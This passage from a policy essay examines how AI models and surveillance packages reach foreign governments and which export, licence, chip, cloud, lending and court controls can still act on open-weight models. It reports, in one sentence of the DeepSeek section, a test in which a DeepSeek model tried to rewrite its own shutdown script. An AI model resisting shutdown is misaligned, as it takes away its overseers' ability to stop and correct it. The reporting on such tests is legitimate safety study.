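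Sharma accepts much of this. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and she describes dependence today as shallow. Her main concern is future releases, because a country that wants to keep up will need better models each year, and the supplier can stop publishing them or attach conditions. Some of this has begun. The Wire China reported in June 2026 that Alibaba's latest Qwen models were available only by subscription, although the company published the smaller Qwen3.8-27B that summer. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement before they offer its Kimi K3. Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on China's most advanced models, and Kotasthane and colleagues expect some restrictions from about late 2028.

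Her concern applies more to a country's economy than to its political police. A business that competes internationally may need the newest model, but sorting social media posts does not require one. The tool in OpenAI's "Peer Review" case was built around a model that can run on a desktop computer. A security service could keep using a 2026 model for years on a growing collection of files.

Dependence on a supplier can also restrain a government if the supplier is willing to withdraw, as Sandvine was in Belarus. Huawei, however, is unlikely to question a ministry that depends on its cloud about political prisoners.

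### The American package

The United States has started its own programme to sell complete AI systems abroad, the American AI Exports Program. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy director, presented it in New Delhi in 2026. According to Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, groups of American companies will offer partner countries a full package, and the government will help by speeding up export licences and providing a dedicated office to broker deals. Finance is to come through the World Bank and the US International Development Finance Corporation. A Tech Corps, modelled on the Peace Corps, will send volunteers to help public services use the technology.

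Fedasiuk describes no condition on how a buyer's police may use the package, but his article is mainly about risks to American security, so he may have had no reason to mention one. Officials can still ask who will use the equipment before they grant the faster licences, but the programme rewards speed, which gives them a reason to keep their inquiries short. The programme is meant to win customers away from China, and some of those customers would be governments that dislike conditions on police use.

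Some products may come with limits that the programme does not impose. A package based on a hosted American model would include the oversight that OpenAI and Anthropic have used against surveillance tools, if the companies applied the same rules to a government as to an anonymous user. A package of American chips with an open model would lack that oversight. Nvidia, which Sharma considers the most active American company in this market, mainly sells chips.

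Washington's export programmes have delivered little to buyers, and Sharma judged in September 2026 that they were "closer to paper than practice". American companies are selling without them, though, and many African national AI projects already depend on American cloud services and grants.

### Compared with Huawei's earlier transfers

Only some parts of the new packages resemble the projects that Carter and Carter studied.

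| | Huawei's transfers, 2000–2017 | AI packages, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Up to 30 per cent below competitors | The model is free to download, but most hardware prices are secret |
| Finance | Chinese aid or credit for every project in the data | Some Chinese-backed money in Cambodia, on unpublished terms |
| Training | Many courses, worth almost none of the total | Huawei promises courses for 300,000 Pakistanis and half as many people in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Sharma |
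| Maintenance | Buyers relied on the vendor for repairs and upgrades | The same for cameras and data centres, while a downloaded model runs without its developer |
| Lock-in | Replacing a network takes years | Replacing a model takes days or weeks, but replacing cameras takes as long as before |

The price difference is largest for the model. Chinese models are cheap even when the developer hosts them. According to Luong, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens in January 2026, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored the same on a widely used index of ability, cost $4.81. But a police ministry that needs thousands of cameras will look first at the price of the cameras.

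The comparison with earlier Chinese technology exports is weakest on finance. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit for a national network, and tied loans later paid for cameras in several African countries. No comparable loan for an AI package is publicly known. The largest Chinese sum in the reporting on Malaysia, 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) from the provincial government of Guangxi, went into a joint AI centre in Kuala Lumpur and was not a loan to the Malaysian state. Terms may become public later, as they did for many of Huawei's projects.

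Replacing equipment is harder than replacing an AI model. Mobile subscriptions in Ethiopia grew more than tenfold in five years, but the government lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some. In the United States, Congress first set aside $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, and approved costs then rose to $4.98 billion. A ministry that wanted to replace Qwen could load Llama onto the same computers, with some work to adapt its software, but it would still depend on whoever maintained its cameras.

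## Which controls can still act on a model anyone can download

The controls on cameras, network filters and spyware mostly work through a sale, and downloading a model does not involve one. A ministry can replace Qwen with Llama without signing a contract with Meta or applying for an export licence. Governments can still act on the developer before it publishes a model, on the computers and services a ministry has to buy, and on the ministry itself through its own country's law.

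### What an end-use control needs

An end-use control permits or forbids an export based on who will use the item and for what. If a German company wants to sell video analysis software to an interior ministry abroad, German law requires it to apply for a licence. Officials can look up how the ministry has treated its critics, and if they refuse the licence, the software stays in Germany. If they approve the sale and later regret it, the company can still stop sending updates, as Sandvine did in Belarus.

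The developer of an open-weight model uploads the files once, to a site such as Hugging Face. At that point officials can identify the developer but not the users. Years later officials may learn that a ministry uses the model, but by then the ministry needs nothing from the developer.

Closed models are much easier to control than open ones. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, according to *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026). A single order to Anthropic was enough because the company keeps the weights on servers it controls. A trade bulletin from Shenzhen dated 6 July lists the order as withdrawn, but Tan reported later that month that Mythos was still available only to selected American organisations.

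The table lists what is left and whether anyone has measured its effect on surveillance.

| Point of control | Status in early December 2026 | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses in model licences | Llama has them; DeepSeek's and Qwen's most permissive licences do not | None |
| US export controls on weights | Published weights are exempt; the 2025 rule on closed weights never took effect | None |
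| Controls on advanced chips | In force since 2022 | Developers report delays; nothing on surveillance |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Proposed in the US in 2024, apparently never adopted | None |
| China's registration of AI exports | In force since 16 October 2026 | None |
| Conditions on loans and purchases | Rarely about surveillance | None, though debt has stopped some projects |
| Courts and regulators in the importing country | Depends on the country | Individual systems halted or delayed |

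### Licences that forbid surveillance

Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3.1, the model named most often in the "Peer Review" code, forbids espionage and collecting sensitive information about people without the rights and consents that the law requires. A police ministry could argue that its own country's law gives it that right. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks the policy, and that user must then delete the model. Disputes go to courts in California, where a foreign government could claim immunity.

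Chinese developers have moved towards licences with no such limits. The licence for DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use, according to Stanford HAI. It also forbade military use. A month later, DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the similar Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences allow any use and mainly require people who pass the model on to include the licence text and copyright notices. DeepSeek still mainly uses the MIT licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Some newer Chinese licences are stricter, but their conditions, such as the one on companies that host Kimi K3, protect the developer's revenue.

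Llama's policy does not seem to have stopped any government from using the model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model. Meta said this was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it announced no lawsuit. Days later it opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. Meta is not known to have taken any action over "Peer Review" either.

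Licences may still influence companies that have lawyers and risk losing other customers. A contractor that sells to European cities, for example, might avoid building a police product on Llama. But it could use Qwen instead, so a ban in one developer's licence does little while equally good models have no such ban.

### American export law and published software

American export rules do not cover software that its developer has published. Software counts as published if the public can get it and pass it on without restriction, and posting it on an open website is enough.

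The exemption is partly about free speech. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software much like a weapon, and a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, sued for the right to publish his code. A federal appeals panel agreed with him in 1999, but the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules. No court has settled whether model weights deserve the same protection. The argument for treating weights as speech is weaker than it is for source code, because programmers can read code and learn from it, while weights are billions of numbers that mean almost nothing to a human reader.

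In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. According to Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), it required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world but did not cover published weights. The government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect and has not replaced it. Cheung and Wang conclude that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights. Since the rule was never in force, it can't have had a measurable effect, and it would not have applied to Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek in any case.

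Blacklisting the developer does not prevent downloads either. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, is on the Entity List, but anyone can still download its models.

The United States could instead order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove Chinese models. Cheung and Wang note that by July 2026 people in Washington were discussing banning open-weight models based on their country of origin. But Alibaba runs a similar site in China, and existing copies would continue to circulate.

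### How much computing surveillance needs

Chip controls can limit surveillance only if surveillance needs the chips they cover. A language model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes. The government in the earlier example, which checks ten million posts a day at 200 tokens each, processes 2 billion tokens a day. With a model of eight billion parameters, such as the Llama in "Peer Review", the work comes to

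2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁹) = 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a day

or about 1.2 × 10²² a year. The January 2025 rule applied to closed models that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is more than 8,000 times as much.

This work needs little hardware. Two billion tokens a day is about 23,000 a second. If one gaming graphics card can process 2,000 tokens a second when it handles many posts at once, the government would need 12 cards. American export controls focus on data-centre chips and don't cover most gaming cards.

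Video needs far more computing. If Kabul's police wanted a written description of one frame every ten seconds from each of their 85,000 cameras, at 300 tokens per image, they would need about 220 billion tokens a day. That is 110 times as much as the posts, and would take nearly 1,300 of the same cards. Chip controls could plausibly slow a project of that size in a poor or sanctioned country. But the police could avoid much of this computing by sampling fewer frames, or by using the search method that compares lists of numbers, which needs less computing.

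Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the best models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity. A ministry that wants to sort social media posts does not need the best models.

### What chip controls have done

The reported effects of chip controls are on the companies that develop models. According to Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026), Moonshot AI estimates that the time between its major releases could double, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) faces delays to its next model. The article also attributes the delays partly to American developers' defences against distillation (training one model on another's answers). These are early reports about releases that may slip into 2027.

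Chip controls may also have encouraged open releases. Cheung and Wang argue that China supports open weights partly because it can't match American spending on computing hardware, and publishing models lets developers around the world improve them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. According to Stanford HAI, many Chinese developers have also adopted designs that need less computing power for training and use. If the controls encouraged these choices, a policy meant to hold back Chinese AI has helped to produce free models that ministries with little money can afford to run. Nobody has estimated what Chinese companies would have published without the controls, and the companies also had commercial reasons to publish. A Zhipu product director said the company changed its mind about closed models after seeing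 the attention DeepSeek's R1 received.

### Cloud companies and their customers

A government without its own hardware can rent computers from a cloud company, but the company can refuse to serve it. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. It does not appear to have adopted the rule. The reporting requirement would have missed nearly all the uses described here, because a ministry that runs a small existing model is not training a large one. The identity checks might have revealed that a customer was an interior ministry, but the proposal did not make political surveillance a reason to refuse service.

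Press pressure led to the clearest example of a cloud company cutting off surveillance. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian and its partners reported that the military's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The Guardian then reported that the unit had moved the data within days of the first article and planned to put it with Amazon. Microsoft could act because it knew who its customer was, but the customer seems to have kept the recordings and lost only a supplier. An open-weight model makes such a move easier, since the customer can take the model with it.

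### China's debate on grading open releases

China's government has the most power over new Chinese models because it can stop developers from publishing them. In 2026 officials, judges and scholars discussed when it should do so. At a May roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would register ordinary open-source technology with the authorities, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology that bears on national security would mostly stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of dangerous models whose weights developers may not publish, such as those that could help someone make a biological weapon.

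The Chinese government moved cautiously. In July, Reuters reported that regulators had met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including open-weight ones. Ten days later, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, and also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster reads the speech as leaving the tension between those two goals unresolved, and later events fit that reading, though some observers took the speech as a promise to keep models open.

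On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of restricted exports. The draft excludes technology that is already public, so the controls would not apply to any Chinese model that people have already downloaded. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would also exclude access through websites, apps and APIs (connections that let other software use a hosted model), but would cover installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers. A ministry spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that exports through open-source release would get automatic licences, more or less on application. Consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministry does not seem to have published a final list by early December.

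One part, which took effect at once, requires companies that sell or license the listed technologies abroad to first register the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. On 22 October an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models.

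The registration form requires almost exactly the information that researchers on digital repression lack. If a Chinese company licensed a listed system to a foreign police force, the ministry would have a record of the buyer and the purpose. But the ministry has not promised to publish these records, and nobody could list the recipients of a public release on the form. Its stated reasons for the controls concern dangers other than repression, such as software that writes malicious code. It promises easier exports to members of the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined as founders in July, and has mentioned no check on how their police would use the technology.

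### DeepSeek's own rules

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December goes further than the draft in requiring separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights. Liu (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains that when the company plans to publish a model, it will test it without the safety filters that run on its servers, because those filters do not come with the weights. In a test by the organisation Concordia AI, reported by ChinaTechNews, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the filters and 12 per cent with them.

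The policy then sorts each model into three levels by comparing it with other companies' models.

| Level | Ability in a given risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Extra risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
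| L3 | At or beyond the frontier | Proof of a wide safety margin, as well as the committee's approval |

The risk areas are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI, but not surveillance. A model good enough to sort posts or summarise police files could therefore pass every test. The standard also changes, since a model that would be L2 today becomes L1 once someone publishes a stronger one. Liu adds that it is unclear whether companies will follow such policies when safety conflicts with profit.

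Chinese officials have little reason to add surveillance to the list, because Chinese police use these models themselves. Webster suggests that officials don't much fear dissidents with open models, since identity checks and monitoring make it hard to organise online in China without leaving a trace. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to change their minds.

### The House chairmen's report

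American politicians also want action on Chinese open-weight models, mainly to protect Americans. On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on China, published a joint report on American companies' use of these models. The House Select Committee on China (2026) announced it under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*.

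The chairmen compare the models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress paid to remove from rural networks. They argue that models are harder to remove because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They also warn that users can strip out a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies use the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory.

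The chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Senator Tom Cotton had made a similar demand about agencies and contractors, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. Such bans would protect American networks if Chinese models do contain hidden flaws, but they would not directly affect police in Uganda or Myanmar.

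Another recommendation is to build competitive American open-weight models. If that worked, foreign governments would have more good models to download, so reducing dependence on China can conflict with reducing repression abroad. The chairmen's concern is dependence on China.

### Lenders and buyers

A lender has a named borrower, a written project and payments it can stop, none of which an export official has with a downloaded model. Standard Chartered could have asked for a data protection law before it lent Uganda $104 million for cameras, and Citibank could have done the same in Zambia. No such condition appears in the public accounts of those loans. Debt limited surveillance when Zambia cancelled the rest of Smart Zambia, but a richer government could have carried on.

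Purchasing rules can also help, as when the American order on spyware delayed Paragon's contract, but they depend on a purchase large enough for someone to notice. Pakistan's regulator bought its new national filter without a public tender. In Mali, the consultant's contract may have been the only one specific to the system that compiles files on people. Loan conditions are more promising for cameras and data centres, which still cost millions, but nobody has compared projects with and without such conditions to see whether the police behaved differently.

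### Courts in the importing country

A court can forbid a use without knowing who made the model, so open weights weaken court bans less than they weaken other controls. Some courts have stopped systems that were already running or about to start.

Buenos Aires began using live facial recognition in 2019 to find fugitives. A judge suspended it in April 2022, and in September another judge ruled the city's use of it unconstitutional because officials had started using it without the safeguards the law required. The case revealed that the city had requested identity data on millions of people, although its list of fugitives had only about 40,000 names.

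In Kenya, the French company Idemia supplied the kits that collected fingerprints and photographs for a national identity system, Huduma Namba. In January 2020 the High Court barred the government from collecting DNA and location data for the system and required proper legal rules before it went ahead. In October 2021 the court ruled the rollout of the cards unlawful because the government had not first assessed the risks to people's data. The decision also affected facial recognition, which depends on a register of this kind. The court delayed the project and forced some changes but did not end it, and in 2023 the government returned with a renamed scheme, Maisha Namba.

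Regulators have more trouble controlling a downloaded model than a hosted service. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italians could still download the weights, and the order did not apply to what they did with them on their own computers.

Laws on how a model is used can still apply once anyone can download it. The EU's AI Act restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, and its general exemption for open-source systems does not cover practices that the Act forbids. But the Act exempts national security, as Uganda's data protection act does, which a government would usually give as its reason for watching its opponents.

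Courts also need someone to bring a case, and a ministry's private copy of Qwen leaves little evidence for a plaintiff to find. Legal protection is strongest in countries with working courts, free media and an active civil society, which is where Carter and Carter found that Huawei's technology did least harm. Judges in Kenya and Argentina, which hold competitive elections, gave rulings that a judge in Myanmar or Afghanistan could not realistically have given.

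### The case for and against restricting open releases

The Mali case is the best argument for restricting open models. If every good model had been available only through its developer, Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account might have shut the system down, at least until the government found another developer willing to serve it.

Governments can already download models good enough to sort posts and summarise files, and a ban on new releases would leave those copies running. A ban would also need the agreement of at least the United States, China and France, since the French company Mistral publishes its models too. If Anthropic refused to serve a ministry, the ministry might get a hosted service from a Chinese company with looser checks on its customers.

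Much of the harm from a restriction would fall on ordinary users. Stanford HAI notes that people took up DeepSeek's models because they were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many uses, although not always the best available. These advantages matter most to a small business or university in a poor country that may be unable to pay monthly for a hosted model. Hosted services can also disappear suddenly, as happened to foreign users of Fable in June 2026. Cheung and Wang say that users in Africa and Latin America have taken up Chinese open models quickly, but nobody has measured how many people there depend on them. The size of the harm to these users is therefore as uncertain as the harm a restriction would prevent.

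If repression is the only concern, the case against a general restriction looks stronger, because a restriction would take useful technology from many people while leaving police forces with models that already meet most of their needs. The case for restriction is better where new models would give governments an ability they lack, most clearly in language. Current models read Uyghur and Tibetan badly, and a good open model for either would make it much cheaper to monitor the people who speak it. The same model would also give those speakers a translator, a tutor and a way to search documents in their own language, and a developer could not publish it for them without also making it available to the police.
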